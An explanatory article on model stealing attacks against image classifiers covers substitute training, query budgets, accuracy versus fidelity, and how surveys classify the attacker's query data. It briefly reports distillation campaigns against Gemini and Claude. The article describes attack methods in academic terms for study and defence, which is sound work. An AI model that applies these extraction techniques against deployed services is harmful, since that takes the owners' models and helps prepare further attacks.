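# Original, problem-domain and non-problem-domain data: how model stealing research defines what the attacker has

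## How a model is copied through its predictions

In a model stealing attack, or model extraction attack, an attacker tries to copy a machine learning model using the predictions it returns. The attacker cannot see the model's code, its parameters (the numbers set during training) or its training data. The attack is possible because many companies sell a model's predictions while keeping the model on their own servers. For example, a customer uploads a photograph, pays a small fee and receives the name of the object in it. The owner has good reason to keep the model private, because building it takes labelled examples, computing time and people who know how to choose its settings.

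*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on these attacks and the defences against them, gives two motives for copying a model. One is to avoid the fees and daily limits. The other is to get a version whose internals the attacker can inspect to prepare a further attack on the original, such as slightly altered images that the original will misclassify. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) adds that a copy can help an attacker recover training data.

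Companies that run large language models now regularly report such attempts, which they usually call "distillation attacks" after distillation, the ordinary practice of training one model on another's outputs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model, apparently meant to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its later post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), claims on early evidence that new countermeasures cut the harvested data by around 90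 to 99%.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures are stronger evidence that people try to copy models than that the copies work well. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Gudibande and colleagues trained open language models to imitate ChatGPT. The imitations picked up its style but were much less accurate on facts. Oliynyk and colleagues also found 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 attack image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, far more than attack any other kind of model.

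### From queries to a copy

The usual method is substitute training. The model under attack is the target model, and the copy is the substitute model. The substitute is also called a "knockoff", "copycat", "student" or "clone". Suppose the target, $f$, sorts photographs into ten classes.

The attacker first collects pictures $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. They need no labels, which is much of the appeal, since unlabelled pictures cost far less than hand-labelled ones. The attacker then sends each picture to the target as a query and stores the answer with the picture. The pairs $(x_i, f(x_i))$ are the attacker's data, and they resemble an ordinary labelled training set, except that the target supplied the labels.

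Next the attacker trains the substitute, $\hat{f}$, on these pairs, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the stored answers as closely as possible. This trains the substitute to reproduce the target's mistakes too. If the target labels a picture of a fox "dog", the substitute is trained to answer "dog". The two models can have different architectures (the arrangement of layers inside the network), as long as they accept the same kind of input and return the same kind of output. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues reports, however, that a substitute at least as complex as the target tends to do better. Finally the attacker, or the researcher simulating one, tests the substitute on pictures that were not used to train it.

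Many attacks query the target in rounds. The attacker sends a first batch, trains a rough substitute on the answers, and uses it to pick the next batch, for instance the pictures for which its predictions are least certain. Other attacks instead recover the target's exact parameters, for example by treating each query and its answer as an equation and solving the resulting system.

How much the attacker learns from one query depends on what the service returns. For a photograph of a cat, it may return only the label, "cat". It may instead return a probability for every class, say 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 spread over the other eight, so the attacker also learns that the target came fairly close to predicting "dog". Some services add an explanation, typically a map of the regions of the picture that most influenced the prediction. Experiments cited in the 2025 review by Oliynyk and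 colleagues found that probabilities produce better substitutes than labels, and explanations produce better ones than probabilities.

The query budget is the largest number of inputs that the attacker may send. The limit can come from the price, a daily cap, or a monitor that blocks suspicious customers. One such monitor can cut a client off after as few as 100 queries. The budget differs from the number of queries an attack needs, because a substitute may stop improving long before the budget runs out. The 2023 survey treated the two as interchangeable. In the 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues separate them. They could rarely work out from a paper how many queries its attack needed, so they recorded the most that each paper used, which is an upper bound on the number needed.

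Most experiments in that review used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. It is doubtful that a real attacker could send that many. The review cites a survey by Grosse and colleagues in which most deployed models accepted no queries and some allowed fewer than 1,000. However, unlimited access was the second most common answer.

### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two common ways to score a substitute. Accuracy is the share of test examples that it labels correctly:

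$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test examples, $y_i$ is the true label of example $x_i$, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Fidelity replaces the true label with the target's answer:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

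Ten invented test images, five of cats and five of dogs, are enough to separate the two. The table gives the outputs of a target and two substitutes, A and B.

| Image | True label | Target | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 5 | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| 6 | dog | dog | cat | dog |
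| 7 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 8 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 9 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 10 | dog | cat | dog | cat |

The target is wrong on images 5 and 10, so its accuracy is 8/10. Substitute A is wrong on images 1 and 6, which also gives it an accuracy of 8/10. But A disagrees with the target on images 1, 5, 6 and 10, so its fidelity is only 6/10. Substitute B repeats the target's two mistakes and makes no others, so its accuracy is 8/10 and its fidelity is 10/10. Accuracy alone doesn't show that B is a better copy of the target than A, which is just another classifier of about the same quality.

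A substitute's fidelity never differs from its accuracy by more than the target's error rate. When the target is right about an image, agreeing with it is the same as being right, so the two scores can differ only because of images the target gets wrong. In the example, the error rate is 0.2, and A and B reach that limit in opposite directions. If the target is right 95% of the time, the scores can differ by at most five percentage points.

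Which score matters depends on the attacker's motive. For someone who wants a free classifier, accuracy matters and A would be enough, but someone who wants to study the target's weaknesses on a copy needs high fidelity. In the 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and note that a substitute's accuracy means little without the target's. A substitute with 80% accuracy matches a target that scores 80% but falls well short of one that scores 97%.

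Fidelity needs no true labels, so an attacker can compute it on any pictures. Each picture uses a query, though, and the review advises counting these checks towards the query budget. Both scores also depend on where the test images come from, because a substitute may agree with the target on nearly every photograph of a cat but on hardly any photograph of a lorry.

### Datasets and distributions

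A dataset is a finite collection of examples, here pictures with their true labels. Researchers normally split it into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they use to check the model on pictures it wasn't trained on. The distribution is whatever produced the pictures and made some more likely than others.

If someone drives around Germany for a week and photographs 1,000 traffic signs, the photographs are a dataset. The distribution they come from depends on the mix of roads, the weather, the camera and how often each sign appears. A second week in the same car would produce 1,000 different photographs from roughly the same distribution, though that would be debatable if it snowed in the second week. When researchers randomly split a dataset into training and test sets, both sets come from the same distribution but have no photographs in common, apart from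 any duplicates. "The same data" can therefore mean the same files or just data from the same distribution, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues uses more exact terms from transfer learning, the study of how to reuse what a model has learned on one task for another. In transfer learning, a domain consists of a feature space and a marginal probability distribution. The feature space is the set of all possible inputs, such as every colour image of a given size. The marginal distribution gives the probability of each input, regardless of its label. Photographs of faces and photographs of furniture can share a feature space but have very different marginal distributions. Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs. Researchers only have samples from it, so when they call the distributions of two datasets "similar", they are usually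 judging by what the pictures show and how people collected them.

A few datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. ImageNet is much larger, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes in its most common version. Attackers often start from a substitute model already trained on ImageNet.

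Of the 47 papers in the 2025 review, 38 test attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10 and 21 on models trained on MNIST. Success on MNIST is weak evidence that an attack will work on harder datasets. For example, Oliynyk and colleagues report that an attack by Milli and colleagues, which queries the model with noise, works against MNIST classifiers but fails against CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### Why the attacker's data needs a description

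In a typical experiment, the same researcher acts as both the model's owner and the attacker. They train a target model on the CIFAR-10 training images, then attack it without using what they know about it. They also choose which images the attacker can send as queries, and this choice strongly affects how hard the attack is.

At one extreme, the attacker has the images that trained the target. The queries are then the same kind of picture as the test images, and they cover every class well. At the other extreme, the attacker has only photographs of furniture. The target still assigns each photograph to one of its ten animal and vehicle classes, so it may label an armchair "frog", and it may almost never predict some classes. The substitute has to learn to recognise frogs from the target's predictions on furniture. An accuracy of 75% under those conditions could well be a greater achievement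 than 85% with the training images, but a reader who sees only the two percentages would rank them the wrong way round.

This is why papers sort the attacker's data by how close it is to the target's, with categories such as original, problem-domain and non-problem-domain data. The category is part of the attack's threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In their 2025 review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of the threat models from the experiments, because only a small fraction of the papers defined one explicitly, and in some of those the experiments did not follow the definition.

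The type of data was harder to reconstruct than some other parts of a threat model. A paper either reports or leaves out whether the target returned labels or probabilities and whether the substitute had the same architecture. But even a paper that names its datasets and says how it divided them can fall into different categories, depending on whose definitions the reader applies.

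## Definitions of original, problem-domain and non-problem-domain data

Nobody has standardised the categories of attacker data. The names come from early attack papers, whose authors needed labels for their own experiments. Survey authors later turned those labels into general definitions, and some of today's disagreements began with how they interpreted the early papers.

### Where the terms come from

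In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues credit the idea of problem-domain (PD) data to an attack that Papernot, Jha and colleagues described in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The attacker there wants a substitute on which to prepare adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that the target will misclassify. The attack starts from a very small set of pictures "representative of the input domain". Against a classifier of handwritten digits, that could be ten images of each digit. The target labels these 100 pictures, the attacker trains a rough substitute $\hat{f}$ on them, and every picture $x$ then yields a new one:

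$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_{\hat{f}}(x)[f(x)]\big)$$

Here $J_{\hat{f}}(x)$ holds the derivatives of the substitute's outputs with respect to each pixel, and $[f(x)]$ selects the output for the label that the target gave. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each derivative, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. So the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the substitute's score for that label. The attacker then adds the new pictures to the old ones, which doubles the set each round, so 100 pictures become 3,200 after five rounds.

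"Input domain" has two meanings in this description. When Papernot and colleagues explain why an attacker can't simply try every input, it means everything the classifier could accept. If a picture has $M$ pixels that can each take $K$ values, there are $K^M$ possible pictures, nearly all of which look like static. A hundred handwritten digits can't represent all of those. The researchers also tried querying with random noise, but this produced no working substitute, which they attribute to noise being unlike the classifier's usual inputs. The starting pictures must therefore represent the usual inputs, which are the second meaning of "input domain". They can still come from outside the distribution of the target's training data, in which case the 2023 survey calls them PD data.

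Later papers describe the data in this attack in three different ways. In 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues used the attack as an example of PD data, describing it as an attack with handmade digits on a model trained on MNIST. A 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues lists it under original data. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper about a defence, describes attacks of this kind as starting from images in the target's own training dataset. That is hard to reconcile with the attack paper, in which Papernot and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the training data. The review's listing is easier to defend, because Papernot and colleagues write that the starting images do not "necessarily" have to come from the target's distribution, which suggests that they tried images from both inside and outside it.

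*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) defines both problem-domain (PD) and non-problem-domain (NPD) data. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image classifier.) PD images come "from the same problem-domain" as the target's training images. NPD images are "random natural images" from large public datasets. The researchers took adversarial examples as a sign that a CNN can operate outside its problem domain, and they needed the two terms to test their guess that a copy could also learn a task without any examples from it.

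Neither phrase explains what a problem domain is, but the datasets they chose are more informative:

| Task | Target's training data ("original domain dataset") | PD data |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in nine classes | Training images of CIFAR-10 | All images of STL-10, another dataset of objects |
| Seven facial expressions | Five databases of faces | A sixth database of faces |
| Crosswalk or no crosswalk in satellite images | 85% of the images from Europe | Images from America and Asia |

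In each row, the PD data has the same classes as the target's training data but comes from another collection or continent. The "problem" in "problem domain" is the classification task. For NPD data, Correia-Silva and colleagues used the same 3,420,662 pictures for all three tasks, taken from ImageNet and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They treated all of these pictures as unrelated to each task, although ImageNet has many pictures of dogs and ships, which are also CIFAR-10 classes.

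Orekondy and colleagues published another influential attack, Knockoff Nets, in 2019. The target's training images and the attacker's images come from two distributions, and the attacker doesn't know the target's. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which tests the attack, the attacker also doesn't know what the target is for or what its output classes mean, and queries it with a subset of ImageNet. Such an attacker couldn't tell whether an image belonged to the problem domain, because that requires knowing the target's task. In practice, the researcher who set up the experiment decides which images count as problem-domain data.

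The same queries can also be close to one target's domain and far from another's. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists four datasets for the models that Knockoff Nets attacked: Caltech256 (general objects), CUBS200 (birds), Indoor67 (rooms) and Diabetic5 (photographs of the retina). ImageNet pictures are surely more similar to general objects than to retinas. Whether ImageNet counts as NPD therefore depends on the target, and a paper that attacks several targets with one set of queries may need a different label for each.

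### The formal meaning of "domain"

In 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues turned to transfer learning because research on model stealing had no clear definition of "domain" of its own. In symbols, the borrowed definition is the pair

$$\mathcal{D} = \big(\mathcal{X},\, P(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature space and $P(X)$ the marginal distribution over it. Two domains differ if they have different feature spaces or different marginal distributions.

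Let $(\mathcal{X}_T, P_T)$ be the target's domain and $S_T$ the finite set of examples that trained it. Let $(\mathcal{X}_A, P_A)$ be the domain of the attacker's inputs and $Q$ the inputs themselves. The survey defines four categories in prose, and they translate roughly as follows:

| Category | Wording in the 2023 survey | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Data "actually used to train the target model" | $Q \subseteq S_T$ |
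| PD | Data from a distribution that "closely resembles the original dataset" | $\mathcal{X}_A = \mathcal{X}_T$ and $P_A \approx P_T$ |
| NPD | "the same type of content as the target model's input" | $\mathcal{X}_A$ may equal $\mathcal{X}_T$, but $P_A$ is far from $P_T$ |
| Artificial | Noise, generated images and inputs found by optimisation | No condition on $P_A$ |

For images, the feature space barely distinguishes PD from NPD data, because the attacker converts every image to the one format the target accepts. Correia-Silva and colleagues did this in their experiment on facial expressions, converting the ImageNet and COCO images to greyscale because most of their face databases were in greyscale. After the conversion, PD and NPD data differ only in their marginal distributions.

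The definition of original data uses neither part of the pair. It depends on whether the individual files in $Q$ are also in $S_T$, and a domain contains no information about individual files. Suppose a researcher splits a dataset at random, trains the target on one half and queries it with the other. Then $P_A = P_T$, the closest possible match in distribution, but (duplicates aside) no picture in $Q$ is in $S_T$, so the queries aren't original data. They aren't clearly PD data either, because Oliynyk and colleagues add that a PD distribution might be "quite similar, but not identical" to the target's.

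Artificial data is defined by how the attacker made the inputs, not by what they look like, so it can overlap with the other three categories. An image generator might produce convincing frogs and lorries, whose distribution is close to that of CIFAR-10, or it might produce coloured static, and both count as artificial. The survey therefore doesn't rank artificial data. It treats original data as the strongest knowledge an attacker can have, PD data as weaker and NPD data as the weakest, since anyone can download some. Artificial data may be more or less useful than NPD data, depending on the method.

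The definition of a domain also leaves out class labels, which transfer learning treats as part of a separate concept, the task. The survey's example of PD data is photographs of human faces, used to steal a face recognition model. Such a model is usually trained to identify particular people, and the attacker's photographs would mostly show other people, so the two sets look very similar but could have entirely different classes. The example makes sense if "domain" means a marginal distribution, but Correia-Silva and colleagues always gave their PD data the same classes as the target, so their experiments do not settle this case.

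All four categories describe only the inputs that the attacker sends. In the facial expression experiment of Correia-Silva and colleagues, every network started from a model already trained to recognise faces. This included the NPD copy, even though the attacker built it without sending the target any pictures from the face databases. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues argue that access to such pre-trained models should count as part of the attacker's knowledge, but they left it out of their comparison because too many papers don't report whether the substitute was pre-trained.

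### How later surveys redrew the categories

Oliynyk and colleagues changed the definition of original data in their 2025 review, which has the same three authors as the 2023 survey plus Kathrin Grosse. Original data now "comes from the same distribution as the training data of the target model". The condition $P_A = P_T$ replaces $Q \subseteq S_T$, so the held-out half of a dataset now counts as original data. They reason that this half is much closer to the training data than anything else they would call PD. They offer the new definition as a suggestion and accept that there are reasonable arguments for other solutions.

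The other three categories changed too. PD data has "the same context as the original data but a different distribution", and NPD data matches neither the context nor the distribution. A data-free category, for attacks said to use no real data, replaces "artificial". "Artificial" described a kind of picture, whereas "data-free" describes how the attacker obtained the substitute, and authors disagree about which stages of the attack the word covers. In the review's diagram comparing attacks, data-free attacks are at the end with the least knowledge, beyond NPD data. In 2023, NPD data was the weakest category and artificial data had no fixed place.

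A survey from the same month has no separate category for original data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, define PD attacks as those with data from the "same or similar distribution" as the target's training data. NPD attacks use data from a different distribution, and data-free attacks use no real data. In the notation used above, their formula for a PD attack is

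$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_A}\big[\,L\big(g(x), f(x)\big) + \lambda R(g)\,\big]$$

The attacker looks for the model $g$ whose outputs differ least on average from the target's over pictures from the attacker's distribution. $L$ measures the difference, and $\lambda R(g)$ is a penalty that discourages some models, typically overly complicated ones. The formula for NPD attacks is the same except that the penalty also accounts for the gap between the two distributions.

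Someone might group the training images with the held-out images because the formula depends on $P_A$ but not on whether the target has already seen a particular image. If the target answers differently on images it trained on, that difference is part of $f$ and doesn't change the attack's classification under the formula. The distribution matters because the attacker minimises the disagreement over $P_A$, but researchers normally test the substitute on images from $P_T$.

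Zhao and colleagues name Knockoff Nets as an example of both PD and NPD attacks. They do the same with ActiveThief, which selects the most informative pictures from a larger pool. These listings can be consistent, because either attack will run on whatever pictures the attacker has, so the category belongs to a particular experiment. Their survey doesn't specify the experiments, so a reader couldn't use its list directly to compare two PD attacks.

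Wang and Luan reduce the scheme to two categories, data-based and data-free, but define the difference in several ways. One definition is whether the attacker has prior access to the target's training data. Elsewhere, they say that data-based attacks begin from "public or domain-related inputs" and that data-free attacks synthesise queries without in-distribution data. These definitions give different results for the attack by Correia-Silva and colleagues, which uses ImageNet pictures. The attacker has no access to the training data, so the attack is data-free by the first definition. But the pictures are public and not synthetic, so it is data-based by the others, which is how Wang and Luan classify it.

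When Wang and Luan discuss defences, they use another pair of terms, "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". In-distribution pictures are the kind a model is meant for, and its owner wants it to stay accurate on them. Many defences assume that an attacker's queries are out-of-distribution, because outsiders rarely see the private training data. One defence they describe, CIP, scores how unfamiliar each query seems and interferes with the answers to suspicious ones. The owner has to pick a cut-off score, which here sets a numerical boundary between the two kinds of data. But that cut-off is specific to one detector and applies to one picture at a time, and it doesn't settle how to classify a whole dataset.

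Some papers do not use these terms. *D-ADD* divides queries into "surrogate or model-generated data", so STL-10 and photographs of furniture would both be surrogate data for an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses 60% of each dataset to train the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. It describes the attacker's data in one of its two attacks only as an "auxiliary dataset". Depending on the definition, the 20% used for the attack could be original data, PD data or neither.

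### The definitions applied to five kinds of picture

The next table applies each scheme to five kinds of picture that an attacker might send to a CIFAR-10 classifier. "Undecided" means that the scheme's wording doesn't settle the case.

| Scheme | The target's own training images | Held-out images of the same dataset | Another dataset with the same classes | Images of other classes | Generated images |
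|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Original | PD | PD | NPD | Undecided |
| 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues | Original | Undecided, nearest to PD | PD | NPD, or PD if they look alike | Artificial |
| 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues | Original | Original | PD | NPD if outside the "context" | Data-free |
| Zhao and colleagues | PD | PD | PD if "similar", otherwise NPD | NPD | Data-free |
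| Wang and Luan, for attacks | Data-based | Data-based | Data-based | Data-based | Data-free if made without in-distribution data |
| Wang and Luan, for defences | In-distribution | In-distribution | Undecided | Out-of-distribution | Undecided |
| *D-ADD* | Undecided | Undecided | Surrogate | Surrogate | Model-generated |

Correia-Silva and colleagues tested on held-out images but never queried a target with any. In the crosswalk task, the test images were the 15% of European pictures not used to train the target. The researchers describe their test sets as coming from the same problem domain. Their entry for generated images is undecided because they discussed altered copies of pictures but not pictures that a program makes from scratch. They enlarged small PD datasets by altering each picture, using 22 kinds of change such as rotation and blurring, with three copies of each, and still called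 the result PD data.

The two entries for *D-ADD* are undecided for a different reason. *D-ADD* presents surrogate and generated data as what attackers use when they have little or no access to the training data. This scheme doesn't cover an attacker who has the training images, and it isn't clear whether it covers one who has held-out images.

### Words without a threshold

Most of the PD and NPD entries depend on words such as "closely resembles", "similar" and "context". Turning "closely resembles" into a rule would require choosing a distance $d$ between distributions and a limit $\varepsilon$, and calling data PD when $d(P_A, P_T) \leq \varepsilon$. This would be harder than it sounds, and none of the schemes in the table does it.

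One standard choice for $d$ is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of pictures, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose a program receives pictures that are equally likely to come from the attacker's data or the target's, and has to guess which. Let $E$ be the set of pictures that it assigns to the attacker. Its share of correct guesses is

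$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}P_A(E) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P_T(E)\big)$$

which rearranges to $P_A(E) - P_T(E) = 2a - 1$. The total variation distance is therefore at least $2a - 1$. If the program is right 95% of the time, the distance is at least 0.9.

Roads, soil and image quality could well differ enough between Europe and America for a program to tell the satellite images apart with 95% accuracy. By this measure, the American images would be nearly as far from the European ones as photographs of armchairs are, although the American images are a standard example of PD data. The distance reflects every visible difference, including those unrelated to crosswalks. A researcher could instead compare the features that a trained network extracts from the images, and American roads would probably be much closer to European roads than to armchairs. But the result would then depend on the choice of network,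 and there would still be no agreed limit on the distance.

"Context" has a different problem, because it can be defined narrowly or broadly. CIFAR-10 has cars and lorries but no buses. If its context is only its ten classes, a photograph of a bus is NPD data. If the context is animals and vehicles, the same photograph is PD data. If the context is everyday photographs of single objects, most of ImageNet is PD data too, and many of the attacks that researchers describe as NPD would count as PD attacks.

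STL-10 has a class for monkeys and CIFAR-10 has none, so Correia-Silva and colleagues removed the monkeys from STL-10, along with the frogs from CIFAR-10, for their object experiment. This does not show that they saw monkeys as outside the problem domain, because they also trained a comparison model on the STL-10 pictures with their true labels, and that model had no output for "monkey". An attacker would not need to remove the monkeys, because the target assigns one of its own classes to every query.

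### When the training data is unknown

Researchers can usually apply the definitions because they trained the target themselves and know $S_T$. They can sometimes know $S_T$ even when the target is hosted by a commercial service. Papernot and colleagues attacked models that MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained and hosted for the researchers' own accounts. The researchers could know the training data even though they didn't know the architecture.

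The attack by Correia-Silva and colleagues on Microsoft's Azure Emotion API was different because Microsoft had trained the model on its own data. The researchers reused the PD and NPD datasets from their facial expression experiment and kept the labels. Those labels are reasonable if PD means "pictures for the same task", since the service classifies facial expressions and the PD pictures show them. They can't be checked under a definition that depends on the training data. Microsoft might have trained on the same public database of faces, in which case the PD pictures would be original data under both the 2023 and the 2025 definition. If it hadn't, nobody outside the company could measure how close the distribution of the PD pictures was to that of the training data.

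The difficulty is greater for models trained on undisclosed data from across the web. Any public picture may be in the training set, so an outsider can rarely rule out that a query is original data in the 2023 sense. Membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's answers whether it trained on a given example, can provide evidence but can't produce a list of the training data. The 2025 definition doesn't help much. If $P_T$ covers most kinds of picture found online, a large public dataset such as ImageNet resembles a part of it, and hardly any natural photograph is clearly outside it.

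The problem domain of a general-purpose chatbot is also vague, since almost any text is a legitimate request. Wang and Luan still apply their two categories to language models. They call an attack data-based when it uses prompts that people have designed or collected for a skill such as summarising code. Their data-free examples include Lion, which generates difficult instructions for the model it imitates and needed about 70,000 queries. These cases differ in who or what wrote the prompts. Nobody outside the company that trained the model could compare the prompts with its training text.

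## How much the type of data changes the result

All of these schemes assume that data closer to the target's makes a better copy. According to *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024), the distribution of the queries directly affects both the accuracy of the copy and the number of queries the attacker needs. The size of the effect is hard to work out by comparing papers, because papers that use different data usually also differ in budget, substitute and method.

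Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, varied these factors separately. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10. SimpleNet, a fairly small network, had an accuracy of 91.76%. The other two were ResNet-34s, which have about four times as many parameters. The one trained from scratch had an accuracy of 93.61%, and the one pre-trained on ImageNet had 97.14%. The researchers tried 180 attack configurations against each target, covering every combination of three substitute architectures, three datasets, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing the queries. The targets returned only labels, and all final scores come from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

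### Three datasets at equal budgets

The original data was CIFAR-10 itself. The problem-domain data was CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and mixes CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet images. A text-to-image model generated the third dataset from short descriptions of the classes. The table shows the fidelity of ResNet-18 substitutes to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with randomly chosen queries. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-34, and these substitutes were pre-trained on ImageNet.

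| Queries | CIFAR-10 (original) | CINIC-10 (PD) | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 20,000 | 92.40% | 87.52% | 76.19% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

Original data produces the best substitute at every budget, but its lead over PD data shrinks from 11 percentage points to less than 4 as the budget grows. Its lead over generated images stays between 16 and 19 points. An attacker with 5,000 CINIC-10 images does about as well as one with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so at small budgets, matching original data takes roughly five times as many queries with PD data. Even 45,000 generated images produced a worse substitute than 1,000 original images.

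With 45,000 queries, the penalty for PD data is between 3.7 and 3.9 points for all three targets. The penalty for generated images varies much more, from 13 points against SimpleNet to 21 against the pre-trained ResNet-34. Against that last target, fidelity fell from 72.14% at 5,000 queries to 69.16% at 20,000, which suggests that differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

Original data has one possible disadvantage. Oliynyk and colleagues also report joint accuracy, the share of test images that the target and the substitute both label correctly. Subtracting it from fidelity leaves the images on which both give the same wrong answer, so the share of the target's mistakes that the substitute repeats is

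$$\frac{\text{Fidelity} - \text{Joint accuracy}}{1 - \text{Target accuracy}}$$

They used this formula to show that substitutes learn a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. By the same formula, the 45,000-query substitutes in the table repeat 30% of the target's mistakes when trained on original data, 43% when trained on PD data and 37% when trained on generated images. The substitute trained on original data repeats the smallest share even though it has the highest fidelity.

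A likely reason is that the target labels almost all of its own training images correctly, so an attacker who queries it with those images sees few mistakes to copy. The substitute trained on original data was more accurate than the target, at 95.29% against 93.61%. Part of the difference could be coincidence, since a less accurate substitute makes more mistakes and has more chances to share one with the target. PD data also does better than original data against the other two targets, although for the pre-trained ResNet-34 the difference is only 9 test images. An attacker who wants to study a target's weaknesses might therefore learn something from PD data that the training images would not reveal.

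### Distance and difficulty

CINIC-10 and the generated images were both meant to resemble CIFAR-10. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tried pictures much less like the target's data. Their targets were a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy and an SVHN classifier with 96.2% accuracy. SVHN is a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Both targets returned probabilities, and the attacker could use at most 50,000 different pictures. The table gives the substitutes' accuracy on the target's own task.

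| Attacker's pictures | CIFAR-10 target | SVHN target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 93.5% | Not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits | Not tested | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 target, the ranking matches what the categories suggest. Using CIFAR-100, which comes from the same large collection of small photographs as CIFAR-10, lowers the substitute's accuracy by less than two points. Using house numbers lowers it by almost 29 points, and using noise produces a substitute that does no better than chance.

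The SVHN target is much easier to copy. Photographs of animals and vehicles are almost as useful as house numbers, and even noise produces a substitute that classifies 84.1% of the digits correctly. The attacker can also leave out five of the ten digits with almost no loss of accuracy, probably because the target returned probabilities for all ten.

Distance can't explain the results in both columns. The total variation distance between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is the same in either direction, yet copying the SVHN target with CIFAR-10 pictures gives 96.0%, while copying the CIFAR-10 target with SVHN pictures gives only 66.6%. Truong and colleagues conclude that success depends largely on how complex the target's task is, and that closeness matters most for complex tasks. They also describe the distances asymmetrically. They list SVHN as differing from CIFAR-10 in both feature space and distribution,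 but list only a difference in distribution in the opposite direction. Both datasets contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the feature space should be the same.

To vary the distance more gradually, they also blended pictures pixel by pixel:

$$x_{\text{in}} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s$$

Here $x_t$ is a CIFAR-10 picture, $x_s$ is a picture from SVHN or MNIST, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only the CIFAR-10 picture) to 1 (only the other one). The substitute's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose. This supports their view that closeness matters for CIFAR-10, but the blended pictures look like double exposures, and an attacker would be unlikely to collect such pictures. The experiment shows how accuracy changes as the original picture fades, but it doesn't rank real datasets by how close they are to CIFAR-10.

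Oliynyk and colleagues also think complexity is important, but they mean the complexity of the attacker's data. Their evidence comes from validation scores. An attacker normally has no test images from the target's owner, so the simulated attacker sets aside 5,000 of its own images and tests the substitute on them. The table compares fidelity on these images with fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test images, again for ResNet-18 substitutes of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

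| Attacker's data | Queries | Validation fidelity | Test fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 67.70% | 71.49% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 77.88% | 89.64% |
| Generated images | 1,000 | 91.22% | 66.32% |
| Generated images | 45,000 | 92.94% | 77.28% |

An attacker with CINIC-10 would underestimate the substitute by almost 12 points at the largest budget. With generated images, the attacker would think it had an excellent copy after 1,000 queries, but the substitute disagrees with the target on a third of the CIFAR-10 test images. With original data, the two scores are close. Oliynyk and colleagues infer that CINIC-10 is more complex than CIFAR-10 and that the generated images are simpler. They recommend using data at least as complex as the original.

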